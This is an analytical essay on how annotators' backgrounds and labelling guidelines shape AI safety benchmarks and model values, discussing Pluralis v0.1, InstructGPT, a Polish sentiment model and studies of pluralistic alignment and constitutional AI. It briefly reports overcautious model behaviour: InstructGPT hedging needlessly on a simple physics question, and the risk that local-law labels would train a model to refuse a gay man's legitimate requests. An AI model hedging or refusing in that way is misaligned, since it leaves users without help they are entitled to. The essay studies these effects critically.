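MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has begun testing models against local laws and customs. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) presents 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Each prompt combines a short text, such as "Should I eat this?", with a picture. Both are harmless separately, but together they can raise a local problem.

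For a sample of prompts, three annotators familiar with the place judged whether each model's answer encouraged harm, danger or an illegal act there, and then whether it respected local values and manners. The clock example shows why the second label is useful. Giving someone a clock injures nobody, but the Chinese phrase for it sounds much like the one for attending a funeral, so an answer that recommends a clock as a present is safe but culturally inappropriate.

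Parrish and colleagues tested three unnamed models with an automated judge built from several language models. In all 42 combinations of model, place and language, the failure score was higher for appropriateness than for safety. On English prompts from Pakistan, for instance, one model scored 0 for safety and 0.41 for appropriateness, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), so a test that measured only safety would have missed the model's failures there.

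The exact scores deserve little trust, for several reasons:

- The samples seem to have been small. The Pakistani scores are all multiples of 1/17 or 1/16, so a single answer could move a score by about six points out of 100.
- For the models with few violations, the automated judge missed 61% to 68% of those that human annotators had found. If people would flag 30 answers, it flags about 10 to 12 of them.
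- Some failures had little to do with culture. In India, 29% of the answers in Hindi and Tamil were badly ungrammatical, compared with 1.7% of those in English.

The researchers describe the results as preliminary, and each model's grades span at least two levels once they account for differences between the judges. The prompts also target cultural traps, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary users encounter them.

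### Uneven records of the Pluralis annotators

The human labels are the standard for the automated judge, which makes it important to know who supplied them. The records differ greatly from place to place:

| Place | Annotators | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | Personal details recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 3 volunteers | 0.91 or more | None |
| India | 12, hired through an intermediary | 0.35 to 0.65 | Age, gender, religion, location |
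| Pakistan | 3 volunteers, including an author | 0.35 to 0.65 | General description only |
| Singapore | 15, hired through an intermediary | 0.91 or more | Age and gender from a voluntary survey |
| South Korea, English prompts | 9, hired through an intermediary | Above 0.9 | Age, gender and city from a voluntary survey |
| South Korea, Korean prompts | 9 of the authors | About 0.5 | Age, gender, city, occupation |
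| Taiwan | Volunteers, number not given | 0.35 to 0.65 | None |

Only 34 of 107 contributors answered the voluntary survey. The Taiwanese and Bangladeshi teams considered personal details irrelevant to the research. But Parrish and colleagues warn in the same paper that labels from a narrow group carry that group's biases, and nobody can check for those biases in those two places. The Bangladeshi team also had a better reason, that three people would be easy to identify.

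High agreement among annotators does not prove a national consensus. Three volunteers who know the same coordinator may agree because they have similar backgrounds. BeaverTails acknowledges this limitation in its own team. In South Korea, annotators agreed much less on the Korean prompts than on the English ones, but a different group labelled each set, so the gap could come from the language, the people or both.

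In Singapore, the intermediary recruited one group of Malay speakers and one of Tamil speakers. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that this left out the ethnic Chinese, who are about three quarters of the country's residents. A Singaporean label on a Chinese custom, such as the taboo on giving clocks as gifts, may therefore be an outsider's judgement.

The work was not always paid either. The volunteers in Bangladesh judged material on self-harm, sex and violence. They received a warning and could take breaks or withdraw at any time. The two intermediaries offered counselling, and one, DesiCrew, also limited screen time and rotated tasks, though the paper doesn't give the screen-time limit or the pay.

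### One answer, judged in Britain and in Singapore

One Pluralis item pairs a picture of an e-cigarette with the question of whether to pack it. Suppose a chatbot says yes, but in hand luggage, because airlines don't want the battery in the hold. This is good advice for an adult flying from London to Edinburgh. But Singapore, India and Taiwan ban e-cigarettes, so for someone flying there the same answer encourages an offence and counts as unsafe.

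Merging the labels can't settle the matter. Imagine a pool in which 80% of annotators judge by British law and 20% by Singapore's, and each is right about their own country. If three of them vote, the answer gets the label "unsafe" with probability

0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 10.4%.

With the proportions reversed, the probability is 89.6%. One pool would usually approve advice that could get travellers to Singapore into trouble with the law, and the other would usually mark helpful advice to British travellers as dangerous. No mix of annotators can produce a label that is right in both places, because the right label depends on the country.

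The developer can store the place with the label and train the model to use it, but also has to decide which place counts. A user who asks the question in London may be packing for Singapore, so the destination matters more than the current location. A better answer would be that the device is legal in Britain and banned in Singapore, followed by a question about where the user is going. Annotators in both countries could call that safe. Many disagreements about local law would disappear if models' answers included the correct law and the place where it applies.

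### Local standards or a common floor

Disagreements about values are harder to resolve. One view is that each country's people should decide what counts as harmful there. The other is that every country should have the same minimum standard, which local annotators can't override.

The case for local standards is partly that local annotators can recognise errors that others would miss. When Parrish and colleagues showed three leading commercial models a picture of camphor cubes and asked in Tamil whether they were edible, all three mistook the cubes for sugar. Camphor is poisonous, and someone who has grown up with it at home or in temples is likely to notice the mistake at once. In another test, one model mistook a poisonous Indian fruit for unripe mango and explained how to cook it in a curry. Annotators who had never seen camphor or the fruit could have approved these answers in good faith.

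Another argument, from fairness, is that people who live with a model's advice have a better claim to set its standards than strangers on another continent. An American annotator who finds deference to parents oppressive, for example, shouldn't decide how a chatbot talks to families in Seoul. Community Alignment supports this argument by showing that one default style of answer leaves many preferences unmet. The higher failure scores for appropriateness in Pluralis also support it, although an automated judge produced them.

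Defenders of a common floor can reply that "local people" in practice means whoever is in the majority, or whoever the intermediary could find. In India, all the annotators who labelled Hindi and Tamil answers for Pluralis were Hindu, so no Muslim would have judged a Hindi answer that insulted Muslims. The third Indian group, which labelled English answers, included two Muslims.

PRISM provides the most direct evidence that majorities can overlook minorities. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 people pick a model for everyone, then checked how others had rated it. When all 100 were white Americans, the American sample as a whole seemed slightly more satisfied than when the 100 were representative of the country, but the non-white participants were less satisfied. A developer who looked only at the national average would have counted this as an improvement. The experiment measured satisfaction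 with answers, not safety or rights, so it doesn't show how much harm follows.

Local law creates a more serious danger, because Pluralis counts a response as unsafe if it encourages an act that is illegal in the annotators' country. Pakistan and Bangladesh criminalise sex between men. Read literally, the definition would make it unsafe for a chatbot to help a gay man in Lahore find a partner, and a model trained on such labels would learn to refuse him. The project also lists breaches of government censorship as an example of what causes cultural offence. The severity scale adds to the problem. The highest of its five grades is for harm described as lethal, illegal or catastrophic, and an answer from Taiwan that called pit bulls good pets received that grade.

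Letting countries add restrictions to a common floor but never remove any would not solve this. It would stop a local majority from approving slurs against a minority, but it would still allow a model to refuse to help the man in Lahore, because that refusal is an added restriction. To protect him, the floor would have to guarantee some kinds of help as well as forbid some kinds of harm. For example, it could require a model to warn him about the law and the risk of entrapment, and still answer his questions about health and safety.

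Someone has to write the minimum standard, and critics can fairly object that past "universal" standards came from a few rich countries. Parrish and colleagues make this complaint about existing safety tests. The objection is strongest against broad rules about politeness, family or politics, and much weaker against a short list that covers poisoning, violence and the denial of urgent medical information. Local knowledge should decide what a plant, a law or a phrase means, but it is a weaker basis for deciding whose safety matters, because the people most at risk may be missing from the annotator pool.

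Researchers could narrow the dispute by recruiting enough annotators from minorities within each country, such as Muslims in India, to report their labels separately. If these groups agreed with other annotators in their country on most items, a single local standard would do little damage, and the floor could apply only to the items on which they disagreed. The records for Pluralis are too incomplete for this comparison, and PRISM has too few people in most countries. Collecting such data could also endanger annotators in a country that punishes a minority, because it would create a list of those who belong to it.

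## InstructGPT and whether annotators' values reach the model

Differences between annotators matter to a chatbot's users only if they change what the trained chatbot writes. InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, is a good test case because OpenAI published an unusual amount about the people who labelled its data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model that often ignored instructions, to follow them. Annotators wrote example answers and then ranked the model's own answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model.

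### How OpenAI chose its annotators

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance platform Upwork. It wanted people who would recognise harmful text and understand what different groups find offensive, but for legal reasons it could not select them by demographic group. Instead, it asked candidates to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

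The answers to this question were self-reports, like a declaration of neutrality, but they are somewhat more credible because people probably know better which slurs they recognise than whether they are biased. For the other three criteria, candidates had to flag sensitive texts and rank answers as the researchers did, and write replies to delicate requests, which the researchers marked out of 7. The pass marks were roughly 75% agreement and a score of 6, and the final choice was subjective. Like the BeaverTails trial, this process could exclude dissenters.

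Only 19 annotators answered a voluntary demographic survey. Ten described themselves as Southeast Asian and six as white, and some chose more than one category. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, followed by American. Fourteen were under 35 and 17 had a university degree. If the team had 40 people, the share of Southeast Asians could have been from 25% to 78%, depending on those who did not reply. The published results don't cover politics, religion or income.

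Seventeen of the 19 also agreed that OpenAI had paid them fairly, and none disagreed. Outlier's annotators sounded much less happy when they spoke to journalists, but OpenAI ran its survey itself, and dissatisfied annotators may have ignored it.

### Whose preferences InstructGPT follows

Screened annotators agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group, hired from the same sources without the screening test, agreed on 77.3%. Screening therefore didn't increase agreement, unless the second group happened to label easier items.

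OpenAI used the second group to test whether InstructGPT had learned only the preferences of the annotators who trained it. The new annotators preferred its answers to GPT-3's about as often as the original team did. The researchers also divided the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the annotators they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. A reward model predicted an annotator's choice about as accurately as another annotator's choice did.

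The small gap of 2.8 points is good evidence that the reward model did not rely on any one annotator's quirks. It is weak evidence about values the whole team shared, because the researchers did not sort the groups by background. If all 40 annotators had disliked jokes about religion, a reward model trained on any 32 of them would have predicted the other eight's choices very well. The second group came from the same intermediaries and may have shared the dislike.

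Most of InstructGPT's training had little to do with annotators' values. Annotators marked 6.9% of the prompts used to train the reward model as sensitive and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgement. Many of the others asked for a story, a summary or a list of ideas. But 1.1% of about 33,000 prompts is still around 365. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one annotator label each comparison, so one person who ranked nine answers to a moral question could supply all 36 comparisons between them.

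Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that InstructGPT follows human values in general. They name four influences on its training data:

- the annotators, who wrote and ranked the answers;
- the researchers, who wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room;
- OpenAI's customers, who supplied most of the prompts for the reward model;
- OpenAI's own social networks, because the waiting list for customers had started with its employees.

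They add that these people are not necessarily the right source of preferences, and that no model can suit everyone at once.

### What a causal test needs

Suppose a model becomes more favourable to gun control after training, and most of its annotators support gun control. This correlation doesn't show that the annotators' views caused the change, because it would also appear if the guidelines had rewarded arguments for gun control or if the developer had changed the other training data at the same time.

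To test whether annotators' values affect a model, researchers could train two copies of the same model, each on labels from a different group of annotators. Both groups would label the same items under the same guidelines, so any difference between the trained models would come from the labels or from chance. To measure chance, the researchers could randomly split one group and train a model on each half's labels. If those two models differed as much as the first pair, the test would give no evidence that the groups' backgrounds affected the models.

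Even when researchers do all this, they can find out only that labels from women and men produce different models, not whether gender itself or something that goes with it made the labels differ. This is because they can randomly assign labels to models but not gender or upbringing to annotators.

### Opinions before and after human feedback

The best-known comparison falls well short of this standard. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave language models questions from American opinion surveys and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Models trained without human feedback came closest to people with lower incomes, people with moderate views, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback came closer to people who were liberal, well-educated, wealthier or without a religion.

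The researchers noted that this shift fits what OpenAI had reported about InstructGPT's annotators. Education fits, since nearly all of those who answered the survey had degrees. The published survey results don't include politics, income or religion, so those can't be compared. But many of the annotators were from the Philippines and Bangladesh, which are highly religious countries, so one would not expect them to make a model less religious. Young graduates who work online may differ from their compatriots, but that is a guess.

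OpenAI added instructions, example answers and customers' prompts, as well as annotators, between GPT-3 and its later models. Any of these could have changed the models' opinions. The comparison shows that a model's opinions can change considerably during this stage of training, but it does not show who or what changed them.

### A Polish model that rated politicians' names

Researchers in Poland came closer to a causal test by changing the training data. In *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) examined their own laboratory's model for measuring how positive or negative a text is. Twenty psychology students had labelled 10,000 Polish social media texts, mostly about politics, with five students labelling each text. They were told to label the emotion they read in the text, not their own reaction.

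The researchers gave the finished model only the names of 24 well-known politicians. A name has no emotional content, so the scores should have been nearly equal. They ranged from 42.3 to 56.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, and politicians of the governing coalition, Zjednoczona Prawica, scored lowest on average.

The researchers then found 459 training texts that mentioned these politicians, removed them and trained the model again with the same settings. The table shows how far each opposition party's politicians scored above those of the governing coalition, after accounting for gender:

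| Party | Position | All texts | 459 texts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konfederacja | Right to far right | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| Koalicja Obywatelska | Centre | +5.8 | +1.6 |
| Trzecia Droga | Centre-right | +5.7 | +3.7 |
| Nowa Lewica | Left | +3.0 | +0.8 |

Removing less than 6% of the training texts shrank every gap. Some bias remained, perhaps because other texts mentioned people connected with the politicians, such as the late president Lech Kaczyński, whose twin brother Jarosław was on the list.

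This is fairly strong evidence that the 459 texts caused much of the bias. It is weaker evidence that the annotators were biased, because removing a text removes its wording along with its score. If people on social media insulted the government more than the opposition, fair annotators would have given those texts low scores too, and the model would have learned to associate the names with insults.

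Plisiecki and colleagues reply that the average score annotators gave to texts about each politician did not explain the model's bias. But this average reflects both the tone of the texts and any prejudice in the labels, so it can't show whether the labels were prejudiced. Annotators could have scored friendly texts about the government too low and hostile texts about the opposition too high, which would make the averages similar while still teaching the model a bias. A better check would be to swap the politicians' names in the same texts and have new annotators label both versions.

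The annotators' own opinions did not match the model's bias well. Fifteen of the 20 answered a two-question survey five months later. All 15 supported the freedom of gay and lesbian people to live as they wish. On reducing income differences, five agreed, five disagreed and five were neutral. The model favoured Konfederacja over Nowa Lewica, although annotators with these views might be expected to prefer Nowa Lewica.

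The researchers suggest that dislike of the government mattered more than left- or right-wing views. This is plausible, but the survey didn't ask about the government. They call the link between the annotators' beliefs and the model's bias "not definitive", which is fair. They are less cautious in their conclusion, where they say models trained on human labels are prone to the same biases as the annotators.

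### Models trained on different groups' labels

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closest to a full causal test in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, and each person rated five answers to questions about gender. Many of the questions were provocative, such as why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". A model without safety training wrote the answers, sometimes with instructions to answer like a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

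Annotators rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that an answer was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, helpful or stereotyped. They were paid about $6,000 in total, or at most $5.48 per person in the final sample. The task was supposed to take 15 minutes, and at that length the pay was at most about $22 an hour.

Ali and colleagues report that men found the answers "18% less toxic" than women did. This figure compares odds, so most readers will think the difference is larger than it is. If a woman had a 50% chance of calling an answer toxic, a man would have a 45% chance. Black annotators were more likely than white ones to call an answer emotionally aware, with a 59% chance if a white annotator's were 50%. Conservatives were also more likely to do so than liberals, with a 56% chance if a liberal's were 50%. Neither ethnicity nor political orientation had a significant effect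 on toxicity ratings.

The researchers then trained separate models on labels from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black annotators, using the same number of labels from both groups in each pair. They used direct preference optimisation, a method that skips the reward model and makes the better-rated answer more probable than the worse-rated one. They repeated the training with seven small open models and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

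Models trained on women's labels scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's labels. Answers were also marked as emotionally aware or not. The share marked as aware was 4.9 percentage points higher for models trained on liberals' labels than for those trained on conservatives' labels, and 4.6 points higher with white annotators' labels than with Black annotators' labels.

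These effects are real but modest beside other choices the researchers made:

| Change in the training | Effect on toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Training on everyone's labels instead of no training | −0.242 |
| Using every label instead of a majority vote | −0.084 |
| Using a five-point scale instead of two options | −0.044 |
| Using women's labels instead of men's | −0.035 |

A developer that focused only on recruiting equal numbers of women and men could therefore overlook a larger effect from how it merges their labels. The questions were all about gender, where women's and men's judgements are more likely to differ than on most subjects, so the gender effect may be even smaller in ordinary training. The seven models also had their safety training removed or had never had any, so labels from a few hundred people may change a commercial chatbot less.

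#### How far the group comparison can be trusted

Repeating the experiment with seven models makes it look more conclusive than it is. All seven learned from the same women's and men's labels, so their agreement shows that those labels affect different models similarly. It doesn't show that another sample of women and men would produce the same difference. Chance matters most for the smaller groups. With 138 Black annotators who each rated five answers, the comparison by ethnicity had at most 690 labels on each side. Training models on random halves of a single group's labels would show how large a gap can arise by chance, but Ali and colleagues do not report that comparison.

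The groups may also differ in ways their names don't show. If most of the Black annotators lived in the United States and many of the white annotators lived in Germany, the comparison by ethnicity would partly be a comparison between countries. Annotators within each group also disagreed a lot about toxicity (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group), so no group had a single view for the model to learn.

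The result is hard to interpret mainly because GPT-4o-mini scored the models for emotional awareness. If it scores emotional awareness much as white liberal annotators would, models trained on their labels will score well even if Black or conservative users would prefer other answers. Two human experts checked 50 of its scores and agreed with 85%, but this can't rule out a bias that the experts shared. People from each group could have judged the finished models instead. The result is evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show that one group's labels are better.

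Ali and colleagues also conclude that keeping disagreement in the data makes models safer, because using every label reduced toxicity 53% more than a majority vote did. But averaging the ratings, which hides who disagreed, worked almost as well as using every label (−0.229 against −0.242). This weakens their explanation, and the advantage may come from preserving how strongly people objected. If two annotators are neutral about an answer and a third strongly objects, a majority vote records "neutral" and an average records a mild objection.

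### Pretraining, guidelines and factual data

A slant in the finished model may also come from the original training text. In the study by Santurkar and colleagues, the models without human feedback already gave answers closer to those of some groups than others. Human feedback doesn't necessarily remove what a model learned from that text. On two tests of social stereotypes, such as whether a model expects a mechanic to be a man, InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3.

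Guidelines can also shape a model in ways that have little to do with the annotators' own values. During training, OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. InstructGPT accordingly followed most instructions, including harmful ones. When researchers asked it for biased and offensive text, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's. For the final evaluation, OpenAI told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same annotator could therefore reward an answer during training and mark it down in the evaluation without changing their views.

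OpenAI also asked annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, which may have made InstructGPT hedge too much. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that annotators had rewarded hedging and that the reward model learned to favour it. They didn't test this by training a model without the instruction, but it is a more direct explanation than unusually indecisive annotators.

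Even data without political preferences can produce a political slant. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Suyash Fulay and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. The models tended to give higher scores to left-leaning political statements, and the bias was stronger in larger models.

No annotator had indicated which policies these reward models should score highly. One explanation is that the underlying language models already associated left-leaning statements with truth or with the style of reliable sources. Another is that the factual data covered subjects whose facts are disputed between parties, such as climate change. The experiment doesn't prove that left-leaning policies are true, since a statement such as "the government should raise the minimum wage" is a recommendation rather than a fact.

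This finding changes what a developer can infer from a slanted reward model. Suppose a reward model trained on preference labels scores left-leaning statements 0.5 points higher than right-leaning ones, and a second model, trained from the same starting point on plain facts, has a gap of 0.3. The developer then has no reason to blame the annotators for the whole 0.5. Their labels might account for the remaining 0.2, or for more if the two kinds of training affect the gap differently.

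### When models make the labels

When a model labels data by applying written principles, as in constitutional AI, the annotators' backgrounds no longer directly affect the new labels. The labels depend instead on the wording of the principles and the choice of model, and the developer can change either and relabel the entire dataset without recruiting anyone. The developer could also easily test whether changing the principles changes the trained model, by labelling the same answers under two sets of principles and training a model on each set of labels.

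Replacing annotators also changes how strongly a preference influences the chatbot. When 62% of annotators preferred to refuse the request for a former partner's address, the reward model scored the refusal 0.49 points higher than the alternative.

Now suppose a model labels many similar pairs under the principle "Do not help anyone find a private person" and prefers the refusal 95% of the time. The lead becomes

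ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 points,

six times as large. Public opinion on the question is the same as before. The reward model treats the judge's consistency as a strong preference, and the objections of the other 38% almost disappear. Asking the same judge 25 times wouldn't bring them back, because its answers aren't independent opinions.

#### Whether model labels favour a demographic group

A developer might hope that a model's labels are closer to a fair average than a small team's. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash with labels from people whose gender, race and education were known. The study used four datasets on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness, including two from POPQUORN, and tried three wordings of each request.

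The models did not consistently agree more with any one demographic group. On POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings they agreed more with white annotators than with others, but on one of the toxicity datasets they agreed less with white annotators. The estimated probabilities of agreeing with one group rather than the other ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, where 0.50 means no difference. How much the human annotators disagreed with each other predicted a model's agreement with them far better than their demographics did.

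Brown and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers need not worry much about under-representing particular groups, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. They divided race into white and non-white, which combines groups with opposite tendencies, such as the Black and Hispanic annotators in POPQUORN. A model could differ from both groups and still appear balanced. The study also didn't compare people by politics, religion or country, and all its texts were in English.

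Two groups can also differ in values even when a model agrees with them equally often. Suppose group A flags the worst 30 of 100 comments as toxic, group B flags the worst 50, and a model flags the worst 40. The model agrees with each group on 90 comments, but it lets through ten that group B considers toxic and blocks ten that group A considers harmless.

These labels also came from plain requests to judge, for example, whether a text was toxic, without a list of principles. The study therefore can't show how a model would label under a developer's constitution. For example, a rule that all swearing is toxic could bring the labels closer to those of people who object to swearing, whatever the model's own tendency.

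#### Whose judgement the principles carry

The people who write the principles have the clearest influence. Ali and colleagues criticise constitutional AI for fixing its principles in advance, which they argue bypasses disagreement and may impose a narrow set of values. The objection is serious when a few employees write rules for users worldwide. However, OpenAI's researchers also wrote the rules for InstructGPT's annotators and selected people who agreed with them, so using human annotators did not prevent a small group from setting the standard.

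Like published guidelines, published principles at least give outsiders something specific to dispute, which the private tastes of 40 contractors do not.

The more specific a principle is, the less it leaves to the model. "Do not help anyone find a private person" almost completely settles the question about the former partner's address. "Choose the less harmful answer" leaves open whether a worried parent's need outweighs the danger to someone in hiding, so the model's choice depends on what it learned from its original training text and from any human labels used to train it. An annotator's judgement from years earlier may therefore affect thousands of new labels, even though the new dataset's record lists no annotators.

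A developer could test whether annotators' values reach the model by training two judges on labels from different groups of people and giving both the same principles. If the judges agreed under specific principles but not under vague ones, the developer would know which principles left room for the earlier annotators' values. It could then rewrite those principles, or ask people likely to suffer from a wrong answer to label the disputed cases.
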